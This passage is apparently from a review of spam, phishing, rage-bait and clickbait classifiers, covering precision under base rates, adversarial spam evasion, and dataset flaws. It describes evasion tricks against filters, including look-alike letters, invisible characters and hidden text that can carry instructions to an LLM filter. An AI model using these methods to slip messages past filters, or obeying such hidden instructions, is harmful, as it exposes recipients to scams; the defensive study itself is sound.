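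| | Balanced test | Random sample, with the test's error rates | 17.4 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 4.11% | 4.11% (assumed) |
| Recall | 86% | 86% (assumed) | 86% (assumed) |
| False positive rate | 18% | 18% (assumed) | 3% |
| Share of posts flagged | 52% | 21% | 6.42% |
| Precision | 83% | 17% | 55% |

The false positive rates, and all precision figures outside the balanced test, are calculated from the study's published numbers and are not its own findings. The test was probably harder than real use, because over half of the pool that supplied its legitimate posts were hard cases that an early version of the detector had rated as likely rage bait. An overall false positive rate of 18 percent could come from a detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of ordinary posts and about a third of the hard ones.

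The 55 percent precision estimate is uncertain too, because the two collections had different filters. The random sample included only posts with more than 50 likes, reposts, replies or quotes, a condition that Qi and colleagues do not mention for the 17.4 million posts. If the true base rate among those posts was 2 percent, precision was 27 percent. In another collection, of 34.5 million posts that had received a reply or quote, the detector flagged 2.45 percent. With the same recall and base rate, correct flags alone would have made up 3.5 percent of the collection, so at least one of those two rates must have been lower there.

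People can rarely check such a calculation, because they can't tell from the flagged items alone which are false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports a test in finance, where the check was possible. The detector looked for sudden price moves in US stock futures and took them as signs of official announcements, such as inflation figures, whose true dates are public. On Federal Reserve meeting days, every flagged event was real, and on the first Fridays of each month, when job figures usually appear, 91 percent were. On a set of business days of which only about one in ten had an announcement, precision was 18.3 percent. That was close to the 17.7 percent the formula predicted and far below the 95.5 percent someone would expect from averaging the first two results.

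Huang and colleagues conclude that precision does not carry over from one collection to another, while recall and the false positive rate do. Their figures only partly support the second claim. Recall was 90 percent on the Federal Reserve's days but about 66 percent on the ordinary business days, and the formula came so close partly because they gave it the recall for each set of days. The rage-bait figures suggest that the false positive rate also changes when the mix of legitimate items changes.

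At 55 percent precision, the detector catches about 1.2 rage-bait posts for every legitimate one it flags, so by the threshold rule, acting on all its flags is better than doing nothing only if L is below 1.2. At 17 percent, L would have to be below about 0.2, meaning that leaving up a rage-bait post is more than five times as bad as suppressing a legitimate one. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.4 percent for nine in ten flags to be right at a base rate of 4.11 percent and the same recall.

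Some spam classifiers get close to that. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, calculate that a text-message classifier with a false positive rate of 0.82 percent keeps a precision of 86 percent when only 5 percent of messages are spam. Rage bait was about as common in the Japanese sample, so the difference in precision comes almost entirely from the false positive rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects computer break-ins. Because break-ins are rare, the software's false alarm rate limits its performance more than its ability to detect them does.

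A service can partly compensate by raising the threshold. If it trained its classifier on a balanced set, it has to correct for the real prior odds, about 1:23 at a base rate of 4.11 percent. A service with an L of 9 should act only when the classifier's odds exceed 9 × 23.3, or about 210:1, which is a score of 0.995. The higher threshold lowers recall, since fewer rage-bait posts will score that high.

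To do this, the service has to know the base rate, which theory can't provide. The number of flags doesn't give the base rate, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed items. Even the 4.11 percent figure is based on a language model's labels for rage bait, so it includes that model's errors. The most direct way to measure precision is to have people label a random sample of flagged posts. Recall takes more labelling to measure, because the missed posts are scattered among the unflagged ones. If the detector really misses 14 percent of a category with a base rate of 4.11 percent, only about six in every 1,000 unflagged posts are misses, and reviewers would have to read over 8,000 to find 50 of them.

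### Spammers who rewrite their messages

The analysis so far treats items as fixed, but a spammer who knows how the filter works can change them. The prize email has odds of 25:1, so a filter with an L of 9 flags it. If the spammer adds one innocent word with a ratio of 1:8, such as another word that people mostly use when arranging to meet, the odds fall to 25/8, or about 3:1, and the email passes with the same offer in it.

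Each extra innocent word divides the odds again, so even a blatant spam message needs only a few to get through. If the odds of spam are a million to one, six words with a ratio of 1:8 are enough to bring them below 9. A high L protects legitimate mail, but it also makes evasion easier because the odds don't have to fall as far.

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer pays for every change and gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through. He makes the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter, provided that it costs less than he gains. The filter's owner then works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into the message that arrived, and adds up their probabilities:

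P(message after rewriting | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would turn into this message

The prize message with the extra word is rare in ordinary spam. But if the filter's owner knows that the spammer would change the original into exactly this version, the owner can add the original's probability to that of the altered version, and the filter can flag it again.

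They tested this on the same linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, that filter missed 164 and the ordinary one missed 408.

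These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know each other's costs, and the spammer knows every word's ratio and believes that the filter's owner is unaware of him. The owner assumes that the spammer plays perfectly. Such a spammer would never send an obvious spam message undisguised if he could easily disguise it, so the model treats that message as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this helped to reduce false positives. On a real mail server, it would let in spam from anyone who didn't bother to disguise it.

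They also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, and the game never settled. Innocent words that the spammer used became common in spam, so the filter began to count them as evidence of spam. He then dropped them, the filter gradually went back to treating them as innocent, and he started using them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game ran.

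Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The attacker can only send test messages to an account and see which ones the filter blocks. He starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it passes, then makes the legitimate message more like the spam one step at a time. At each step he either undoes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with a single new one, and he keeps the change if the message still passes.

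When the attacker can no longer replace two changed words with one and still get past the filter, the message has at most twice as many changed words as the fewest needed. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, the most useful of them would lower the spam score more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so another swap would be possible. The proof covers any filter that adds up a weight for each word present, including naive Bayes, and the number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words. It does not cover transformers, in which a word's effect depends on the words around it.

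Lowd and Meek tried the method on filters they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. The attacker could use the 1,000 most common English words in that mail. Against naive Bayes, the median attack changed 34 words and took about 25,000 test messages. Against another filter of the same additive kind, it changed 12 words and took about 10,000. The attacks never changed over 50 percent more words than the best possible evasion. With a whole dictionary, the attacker needed fewer changes but several times as many tests.

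An attacker can easily run thousands of tests if nobody notices them, but a mail service keeps a record of the sender, which Lowd and Meek's model leaves out. The model also assumes that the filter stays the same during the tests and always gives a clear answer. Lowd and Meek ask whether an evasion would survive frequent retraining. Evasion is also harder when a platform demotes posts without telling the poster, because the attacker has to guess from a drop in views whether the classifier caught him.

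### Honest writers who adapt too

Legitimate senders, like spammers, reword their messages to keep them out of the spam folder, but Dalvi and colleagues assume that only spammers do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) allows anyone to adapt. One side publishes a classifier, and everyone else may then change their features, at a known cost, to be accepted. The publisher wants decisions that are correct for each person's original features.

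Suppose a platform gives each account a trust score and pays only the accounts it accepts. Honest accounts have at least 50 points, bait accounts have fewer, and anyone will put in the effort to gain up to 20 points if that gets them paid. If the published threshold is 50, bait accounts with 30 to 49 points raise their scores to 50 and get paid. If the threshold is 70, no bait account can reach it, but honest accounts with 50 to 69 points can, so the platform pays every honest account and no bait accounts.

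Hardt and colleagues prove that this kind of shift gives nearly the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable". In the simplest such case, every state has a price, moving to a more expensive state costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. For spam, the price can be what a message is worth to the spammer, who loses money if he removes the link to his malware. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method used an assumed cost function and was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

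Separable costs are convenient but restrictive, because they make moving between any two states free in at least one direction, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out. Yet it takes work both to rewrite a joke as a news report and to turn the report back into a joke. That paper allows more general costs and lets people want different outcomes. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that the classifier's owner knows people's costs, so the owner has to learn from how they respond to a series of classifiers. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the usual assumption is still that everyone shares one cost function and the owner knows it.

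More importantly, Hardt and colleagues count only whether the final decisions are correct. In the example, the threshold of 70 makes honest accounts with 50 to 69 points work to get what they already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to deserving people the "social burden". They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in accuracy from guarding against gaming increases this burden. A threshold of 60 would let some bait accounts through but would require less work from honest ones, and Milli and colleagues argue that such a compromise will often be the right choice. The burden can also be unequal. A large company can pay someone to keep its newsletters out of the spam folder, while a village choir that can't afford to may lose its readers.

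These models still treat each item as truly good or bad. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, instead consider ordinary users who exaggerate because a trend rewards it. A user whose honest opinion is x posts a version z, which earns more the further it goes in the direction of the trend e, but costs c times the squared distance between z and x. Without a filter, the best choice is

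z = x + e / (2c)

On a scale of anger where the reward is 1 per point and c is 0.125, someone whose honest opinion is at 3 posts at 7. If the platform removes everything above 5, that person posts at 5, which is closer to what they think. But someone whose honest opinion is at 6 also has to come down to 5 or have their post removed. Ahmadi and colleagues don't count that as distortion because they treat a move towards the platform's guidelines as beneficial, but whether it is beneficial depends on whether the limit was right.

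The filter reduces exaggeration most when many posts lie close to its limit, but it then also removes many posts. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore cap the share of users whose preferred version the filter would block, and look for the filter that prevents the most exaggeration within that cap. Finding that filter is NP-hard even when the filters are simple. They offer an approximate method, which they tested only on synthetic data.

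None of this theory measures how much effort real attackers need to adapt. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that their spammer gained 20 units and lost one for each changed word, and LLMs make such changes much easier. In the models, easier rewriting leads the spammer to disguise more of his messages and forces a platform that guards against gaming to raise its threshold further, which increases the burden on honest writers. Evidence that is hard to fake then deserves more weight. Milli and colleagues give the example of ranking pages on a social network, where likes may be informative but are easy to manufacture, so a classifier designed to withstand gaming gives them little weight.

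## Tests on spam, and on spam rewritten to get through

Spam filters have scored well on public test collections for over twenty years. One filter that Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested in 2000 misclassified 128 of 2,893 messages, an accuracy of 95.6 percent. For *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), Tang and Li fine-tuned BERT on LingSpam, a version of the same collection, and it reached 99.65 percent. BERT also scored about 99 percent on the Enron collection, which combines spam with email from an American energy company, and 97.9 percent on the SMS Spam Collection, 5,572 text messages from about 2012. GPT-2, an early text-generating model, did about as well.

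### Why near-perfect scores say little

These collections are easy partly because the legitimate messages in each come from so few places. Most of LingSpam's come from one mailing list for linguists. Tang and Li looked for words that occur only in legitimate mail and found "phonetic" and "grammar" in LingSpam, and the surname "Kaminski" in Enron. A classifier can therefore score well by learning what linguists or Enron employees write about, much as "Lisp" identified Graham's own mail. Spammers also send the same text to many people, so a random split can put near-copies of one message in both the training set and the test set.

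Scores drop sharply when the training and test messages come from different collections. BERT trained on Enron flagged 80 percent of the legitimate text messages in the SMS collection as spam, and GPT-2 flagged 71 percent. When trained on the SMS collection and tested on Enron, which is half spam, both were right about 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. These tests measure how well a filter handles messages from an unfamiliar source. Tang and Li call them a simulation of data poisoning, but nobody tampered with the training data.

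Old training data causes a similar failure. Salman and Basta trained several older types of classifier on the SMS collection and tested them on spam reported between 2020 and 2023. A support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight, caught 7.2 percent of the newer spam. A random forest, which takes a majority vote of many decision trees, caught 15.2 percent, and the best neural network caught 29.2 percent. All of them still flagged under 2 percent of legitimate messages, so users would have noticed only more spam getting through.

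The same random forest was reportedly 99.98 percent accurate on the old messages, but that figure is doubtful. Salman and Basta say they set aside a fifth of the collection for testing, which would contain about 150 spam messages. Missing just one of them would lower recall to 99.3 percent, yet they report 99.87 percent. That matches missing one of the roughly 750 spam messages in the whole collection, so they either pooled several splits or tested the classifier on messages it had trained on.

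Mixtral, an open LLM from the French company Mistral AI, did much better. After fine-tuning on the same older messages, it caught 81.1 percent of the newer spam. With five recent examples in the prompt, it caught 92.8 percent and flagged 0.5 percent of legitimate messages. The comparison favours Mixtral, though, because it came out in late 2023 and its pre-training text may include warnings about the scams in the test.

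Newer training data can improve a spam classifier as much as a newer kind of model can. Salman and colleagues downloaded ready-made spam classifiers from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and got 11 of them to run. The seven that were more than 80 percent accurate, most of them BERT-type, still missed between 9 and 32 percent of spam, perhaps because their makers had trained them on old collections. A BERT classifier that the researchers trained on messages from 2012 to 2024 missed 1.06 percent. It also caught 910 of 913 scam texts submitted to the website Smishtank in 2024. However, some of its training data was equally recent, and Smishtank contains no legitimate messages, so that test doesn't measure false positives.

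Retraining is therefore the main defence against spam that changes over time, but a classifier cannot learn from a new kind of spam until somebody has received and reported it.

### LLMs against trained classifiers

Salman and Basta's main experiment and the 2026 study by Salman and colleagues drew on almost the same collection of about 67,000 text messages. Each tested on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, so their results can be roughly compared. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the precision each classifier would have if 5 percent of messages were spam.

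| Classifier | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision at 5% spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt without examples | 14.3% | 0.2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek, prompt without examples | 15.4% | 0.8% | 85% |
| Mixtral, prompt without examples | 8.1% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), prompt without examples | 1.6% | 52.6% | 9% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), fine-tuned | 9.5% | 0.04% | 99% |
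| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 1.9% | 1.0% | 84% |
| SVM on word counts | 9.5% | 0.3% | 94% |
| fastText | 2.7% | 0.3% | 94% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1.1% | 0.3% | 95% |

Training on labelled messages mattered more than model size. The program fastText, which averages embeddings of words and word fragments, uses a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computing power and missed far less spam at a similar false positive rate. Without training on labelled messages, the LLMs differed mainly in how readily they classified messages as spam. Llama 2 caught nearly all the spam because it flagged most messages, including over half of the legitimate ones, such as "YES! We should all have dinner! I miss you dearly!"

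Better prompts narrowed the gap. GPT-4 reached its highest accuracy, 97.6 percent, when the prompt contained examples and told it to work through a list of questions about the message before answering. This prompt cut the share of spam it missed to 3.9 percent but raised the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. If 5 percent of messages were spam, precision would fall from 96 to about 85 percent, so a service that mainly wanted to avoid false positives would do better with the simpler prompt.

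Spam-filtering apps for text messages did worse than the best trained classifiers. Salman and colleagues sent messages from a newly registered SIM card to phones running three of these apps, and checked by hand what each app flagged. The best, Mezo, missed 8 percent of spam and flagged 4 percent of legitimate messages. SMS Shield and VeroSMS missed 27 and 24 percent of spam. Three general online spam-detection services did even worse, though they were designed for email and other text. SpamHunter missed 85 percent of the spam, and Plino flagged 65 percent of the legitimate messages.

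### Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters

The simplest way to disguise spam is to change its spelling so that people can still read it but software no longer recognises the words. A spammer can misspell a word, put a space in the middle of it, insert characters that a phone doesn't display, or replace a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet.

A classifier that counts words has no entry for an altered word, so it loses that word as evidence. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, and it can often still recognise a misspelled word from the fragments and the surrounding text. A letter from another alphabet is harder to handle because it produces fragments that rarely occurred in English training text. Large LLMs cope better, probably because they were trained on enormous amounts of web text, including typing errors.

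Both groups of researchers tested this on a small set of spam messages. They altered only common spam words, changing at most one character per word in most tests, and left links and phone numbers alone. The table shows the share of spam that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Space inside a word | Extra letter | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
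| SVM on word counts | 77% | 13% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| fastText | 97% | 76% | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| Mezo app | 90% | 47% | 63% | 43% | 41% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99% | 94% | 97% | 95% | 41% |
| DeepSeek, prompt only | 89% | 92% | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

The older classifiers fell much further than the LLMs. BERT was in between, withstanding everything except look-alike letters. DeepSeek did somewhat worse only against invisible characters and a trick that reverses the order in which text is displayed. The reversal trick matters little for text messages, because it didn't survive sending when Salman and colleagues tried it on real phones. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone.

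The figures for LLMs are probably too high, because the altered set contained only spam. A model that flags any strange spelling scores perfectly on such a set, even if it also flags every legitimate message with typos. Treating strange spelling as suspicious may be why GPT-4 and DeepSeek caught more spam after extra letters were inserted. The smaller Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, caught at least 95 percent of the spam in every version, but in the main test it flagged 48 percent of legitimate messages.

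GPT-4 caught 98.7 percent of the unaltered spam in this set but only 85.7 percent of the spam in the main test, from which the set was supposedly drawn at random. That gap is too wide to be chance, so only the change from one column to the next in each row is informative. The researchers also seem to have given every model the same altered messages. An attacker who kept rewording a message until GPT-4 let it through might do better.

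### Defences against altered spelling

Normalisation converts altered text back to ordinary text before a classifier processes it. For instance, software can delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters with the usual ones. It shouldn't delete every invisible character, since some emoji and some scripts, such as Persian, need them to display correctly.

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues trained five older types of classifier on 24,000 phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal money or passwords, and 96,000 legitimate ones. They added automatic spelling correction and a program that splits words that have been run together. The best classifier, a small neural network, reached an F1 score of 0.995 on test emails from the same years as its training data and 0.844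 on later emails.

On those later emails, the extra cleaning made this network slightly worse. Its F1 score without the cleaning was 0.866. The published precision and recall imply that cleaning raised the false positive rate from 3.6 to 5.5 percent, possibly because spelling correction also changes names and jargon in legitimate emails.

The researchers then attacked 498 of the later phishing emails with four programs, which altered letters in an email until the network let it through or the attack failed. Afterwards they cleaned the altered emails and classified them again. The table gives the share of all 498 that the network caught in the end. These shares are calculated from the study's counts, assuming that emails the network missed from the start stayed missed and that emails on which an attack failed stayed caught.

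| Kind of change | Basic cleaning only | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 character edits per email | 40% | 78% |
| Up to 16 character edits, including look-alikes | 49% | 79% |
| Character edits that preserve the overall meaning | 60% | 57% |
| Typing errors, one per word | 87% | 83% |

Cleaning helped a great deal against the first two programs but made results slightly worse against the others. The gains may not last, because the programs chose their changes without taking the cleaning into account. A spammer who knew about the correction step could run messages through it and keep only the changes that survived.

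Adversarial training adds altered spam to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise it. When Salman and colleagues did this with BERT, the share of spam with look-alike letters that it caught rose from 41 to 99.5 percent, and it caught at least 94.6 percent under every other kind of alteration tested. The share of ordinary messages wrongly flagged as spam also rose, from 0.30 to 0.82 percent. If 5 percent of messages are spam, this lowers precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, from about 95 to 86 percent. The paper describes the altered training messages as coming from the training set in one section and from the test set in another. If they came from the test set, the scores are too high.

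The benefit carries over only to similar tricks. The researchers repeated the experiment but trained BERT on just two kinds of alteration, extra letters and invisible characters. It then withstood other misspellings almost as well as if it had trained on them, but it caught only 79.7 percent of spam with look-alike letters. A filter can therefore learn to handle a family of tricks by training on one of them, but a spammer who invents a new family has an advantage until the filter is retrained.

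Salman and colleagues also combined seven classifiers of different types, hoping that a trick that got past one would be caught by another. When one classifier's flag was enough, the system caught 85 percent of spam with look-alike letters. When a majority had to flag a message, it caught only 18 percent, because the same trick got past most of them. But the first rule also flags every legitimate message that any classifier flags. One of the seven flagged 2.9 percent of legitimate messages by itself, so if 5 percent of all messages were spam, at most about 64 percent of the flagged messages would be spam.

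Another approach changes how software turns words into numbers. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a text encoder, developed by Google researchers, that represents each word by its characters instead of looking up the word or its fragments in a fixed vocabulary. A small network then compresses the result into 256 numbers. The researchers trained that network on pairs of words so that different spellings of one word get similar numbers. "Pirze" should therefore get numbers close to those for "prize", and the classifier needs no separate step to correct spelling. In their comparisons, classifiers that used RETVec were about as accurate as others on normal text and much more resistant to typing errors and character-level attacks. RETVec does not protect against attacks that spell every word correctly.

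### Innocent words and hidden text

A spammer can add innocent words instead of disguising suspicious ones. Each added word lowers the odds naive Bayes gives that the message is spam, so that filter is an obvious target. Tang and Li tested whether BERT and GPT-2, which take word order into account, are harder to fool. They attacked a simpler SVM classifier to find words that made it pass spam, and found 11 for the Enron collection. They then added those words to spam that BERT and GPT-2 normally caught.

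The two models missed about 1 percent of Enron spam before the attack. They missed 2 to 5 percent when the added words came at the end of the email, about a third when the words came after the first sentence, and 38 to 50 percent when the researchers had built the words into a proper sentence. When the words came at the very beginning, both models missed all the spam.

Tang and Li attribute this to the influence of early text on how a model interprets what follows. A simpler explanation is that their classifiers took in only the first 32 tokens of each email, or perhaps two dozen words. Words added at the start probably filled that space, so the classifier never received the spam, while words added at the end usually fell outside it. The experiment shows that words found by attacking one classifier can defeat another that the attacker has never seen, but not that a modern LLM given the whole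 email would be fooled.

The obvious defence is to score every part of the message separately and act on the worst score, so that innocent text can't dilute the spam. But this makes long newsletters more likely to be wrongly flagged. If each part independently has a 0.5 percent chance of a false positive, a newsletter with 20 parts has a nearly 10 percent chance of being flagged.

Spammers can also hide the innocent text, for example in white letters on a white background, so that it doesn't put off human readers. This works on any classifier whose input is the email's underlying code instead of what the reader sees. If the filter is an LLM, the hidden text can also contain instructions to the model. A filter can respond by reconstructing the visible page and classifying only that, which takes more computation. Hidden text isn't proof of spam, since many honest newsletters hide a line that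 mail programs show as a preview.

### Spam that a language model wrote

Spammers can use LLMs to write every message afresh, without the spelling mistakes and stock phrases that used to give them away. This should hurt word-counting filters most, since a paraphrase can avoid every word they have learned to associate with spam. Salman and colleagues tested a mild form of rewriting by swapping common spam words for related ones. The SVM caught 77 percent of spam before the swap and 14 percent after, while BERT fell only from 99 to 97 percent. In Salman and Basta's version of the test, GPT-4 caught over 99 percent.

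Kulal and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3 write phishing emails from scratch. Their best neural network caught all 88 in the test. The weakest classifier, which used only word frequencies, caught 67 percent with basic cleaning. Spelling correction helped some classifiers and hurt others. It raised the weakest one to 73 percent but cut another from 93 percent to 47 percent.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had written about 300 emails, and the researchers discarded most of them as unconvincing. They also didn't ask the models to write emails that would get past a filter. The bigger problem is that all the legitimate emails in the study came from Enron between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2024. The network may have learned to tell Enron's mail from everyone else's, in which case it would also flag a real bank's email from 2025.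 Kulal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a filter's accuracy fell from 96 to 78 percent on spam that ChatGPT had written.

The best defence against paraphrase is to judge what a message asks for, since a phishing email still has to get the reader to click, call or pay. But real banks and delivery companies ask for the same things, so this defence works less well the more honest mail resembles the scam.

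### Poisoned training reports

Spammers can mislead filters that learn from user reports. Suppose "Thursday" occurs in 8 percent of the legitimate emails in a filter's training data and 1 percent of the spam (100 of 10,000 messages). The word then counts 8:1 in a message's favour. If a spammer sends 1,000 junk emails containing "Thursday" and the recipients report them, the word will occur in 1,100 of 11,000 spam messages, or 10 percent. It will then count slightly against a message, so legitimate emails arranging a Thursday meeting will be more likely to be marked as spam. A spammer can also open many accounts and use them to mark his own messages as "not spam".

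Naive Bayes is especially vulnerable to false reports because each report directly changes its word counts. Fine-tuned models are vulnerable when retrained on reports, and so are LLMs that retrieve reported messages as examples. An LLM that works only from a fixed prompt doesn't learn from reports, so false ones can't poison it, but it also misses the useful information in honest ones.

A service can give less weight to reports from new accounts, limit how much any one account counts, and test each retrained filter on a fixed set of messages with trusted labels before using it. But spammers can let their accounts age, and the fixed set gradually goes out of date. These experiments altered only the messages, not the reports, so they don't show how much poisoning real services face.

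### What tests on text leave out

Some messages can't be classified from their text alone. Salman and Basta counted it as an error when Llama 2 let through a text message that gave a password reset code from Chase Bank and asked the recipient to call if they hadn't requested it. A real bank might send the same words, so whether the message is a scam depends on who sent it and who answers the phone.

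Messages that even an expert couldn't classify without further information, such as the sender's address, seem to be common among those that people wonder about. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 items, many of them from a Reddit forum where users ask whether something is a scam. They labelled 29 percent "uncertain" for this reason. Nine LLMs then had to choose between "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". The best, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, was right 65 percent of the time, and OpenAI's o1 was right 64 percent. Always answering "scam" would have scored 47 percent.

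These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but no model can work out a sender's address from text that doesn't include it. A fine-tuned BERT did worse than the leading LLMs and had particular trouble with kinds of scam it hadn't trained on. The result was the opposite for ordinary text messages, where BERT had trained on thousands of examples from the same collection as the test.

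A real filter would have used more than the text. Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card so that the sender's history could not affect the result. Phone companies also check how a message was routed and how many similar ones are being sent, and email services check the sender's domain and past complaints. An altered message that gets past the text classifier may still fail those checks, so these experiments probably overstate how much altered spam would reach people. The experiments also leave out sender reputation, so they can't measure how often a poor reputation causes a filter to block a legitimate sender.

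## Tests on clickbait headlines and misleading thumbnails

Researchers have reported accuracies of 93 to 98 percent for clickbait classifiers, almost as high as for spam filters. Both results are partly due to test collections in which the source of a text often gave away its label. In several widely used clickbait collections, labels were based on the publisher, so a program could score well just by recognising the publisher. Similarly, most legitimate messages in the old spam collections came from a few places, such as one mailing list for linguists.

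### Labels that follow the publisher

For *Stop Clickbait* (2016), Chakraborty and colleagues gathered headlines by website. *YTClickbait21K* (Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection as about 15,000 headlines, half of them clickbait. A classifier that used cues such as exaggerated words, determiners and the pattern of common words told the two halves apart with 93 percent accuracy. Another team later reached 98 percent on 32,000 headlines, half of them clickbait. Michaluk and colleagues used a collection of the same size from BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova and similar outlets, so it is probably the same one.

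If a test labels headlines by source, a classifier could score 98 percent by recognizing publishers' styles, without learning anything about curiosity gaps. Suppose a viral site publishes "How To Descale A Kettle In Five Minutes" and a news agency publishes "Minister quits after remark about colleague". Only the second headline withholds information, but labeling by source marks the first as clickbait and the second as legitimate. A classifier that has learned the two publishers' styles makes the same mistakes, which are scored as correct because they match the labels.

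Mordecki and colleagues make this argument about *Stop Clickbait* and other influential studies, and add that reputable outlets publish clickbait too. In their sample from 18 well-known Spanish-language outlets, about 29 percent of the tweets were clickbait, a share calculated from their published scores. Labels based on reputation would have been wrong for all of those tweets. Some researchers instead take clickbait from forums that expose it and legitimate headlines from news forums, which creates the same problem because the two kinds of forum cover different topics and draw on different sites.

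Word counts should be almost enough to separate clickbait from other headlines when the two groups differ mainly in topic and style. Michaluk and colleagues took their English headlines largely from existing datasets of this type. On those headlines, a classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for embeddings from a commercial model. On the Spanish tweets, which people had read and labelled one at a time, a similar word-counting classifier reached only 0.61, while a fine-tuned transformer reached 0.84. The English test was half clickbait and had far more training data, which also helps word counts, so the labelling may explain only part of the difference.

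The Clickbait Challenge 2017 avoided the shortcut by having crowdworkers grade each post, so any of its 27 US news outlets could supply both clickbait and ordinary posts. Thirteen systems entered the competition. The best later result that Mordecki and colleagues know of is an F1 score of 0.74, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model in 2020. An F1 score for a minority category can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 98 percent on a balanced set, but the task was clearly harder. Each crowdworker could decide what counted as clickbait, so some of the model's errors are on posts that people also disagreed about.

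### Headlines that people labelled one by one

Mordecki and colleagues tried to remove that disagreement with their strict curiosity-gap rule. They drew 3,500 tweets at random from more than half a million posted by 18 outlets between October 2020 and October 2021, with at least 150 from each outlet. After fine-tuning, BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, caught 89 percent of the clickbait in the test, and 80 percent of the tweets it flagged were clickbait.

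GPT-4 caught 25 percent of the clickbait, for an F1 score of 0.37. A rule that flagged every text containing a question mark did slightly better, at 0.41. But the prompt only asked whether the headline was clickbait and did not include the definition. The low score therefore shows that GPT-4's default judgments matched the strict definition poorly, but not how well it could have applied that definition if given it.

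A 2025 workshop on Spanish and related languages used the same team's data for a public competition, also called TA1C. *Overview of IberLEF 2025* (González-Barba, Chiruzzo and Jiménez-Zafra, 2025) reports that 13 teams submitted detection results on 700 new tweets with hidden labels. The winning team combined several fine-tuned transformers and reached an F1 score of 0.816. That is slightly below BETO's 0.84 on the earlier test, but each test contained only about 200 clickbait tweets, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

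A hidden test can also reveal whether a classifier has merely learned quirks of its training data, but only if its score is compared with an earlier one on the same measure. In *Fing-Udelar-Students Participation in TA1C at IberLEF 2025*, Díaz Cerecetto and Paiva (2025), who came fourth, report a score of 0.893 in their own trials and 0.805 on the hidden tweets. Most of the fall probably comes from a change of measure. The trials used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for clickbait and ordinary tweets, and ordinary tweets are easier to classify. The hidden-test score appears to cover clickbait alone, because it is exactly the harmonic mean of the single precision and recall they report. If 29 percent of the hidden tweets were clickbait, macro-F1 there would be about 0.86, so the fall on the same measure would be about 0.03.

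People agree much less on what counts as clickbait when they have no strict rule to follow. For *What Makes You CLIC* (2025), Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues collected 2,907 Croatian headlines published by 30 outlets between 2000 and 2024, and had five volunteers judge each one without seeing the article. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53, compared with 0.825 for the Spanish tweets. The volunteers called 53 percent of the headlines clickbait. BERTić, a transformer pre-trained on Croatian and closely related languages, reached an F1 score of 0.78 after fine-tuning.

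Every prompted LLM did worse, and their scores were erratic. GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 when the English prompt only asked for a classification, 0.43 when the prompt also defined clickbait, and 0.68 when it included examples instead. The best prompted score, 0.73, came from Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. These scores are weaker than they look, because a program that flagged every headline would score about 0.7 on a set in which slightly over half the headlines are clickbait.

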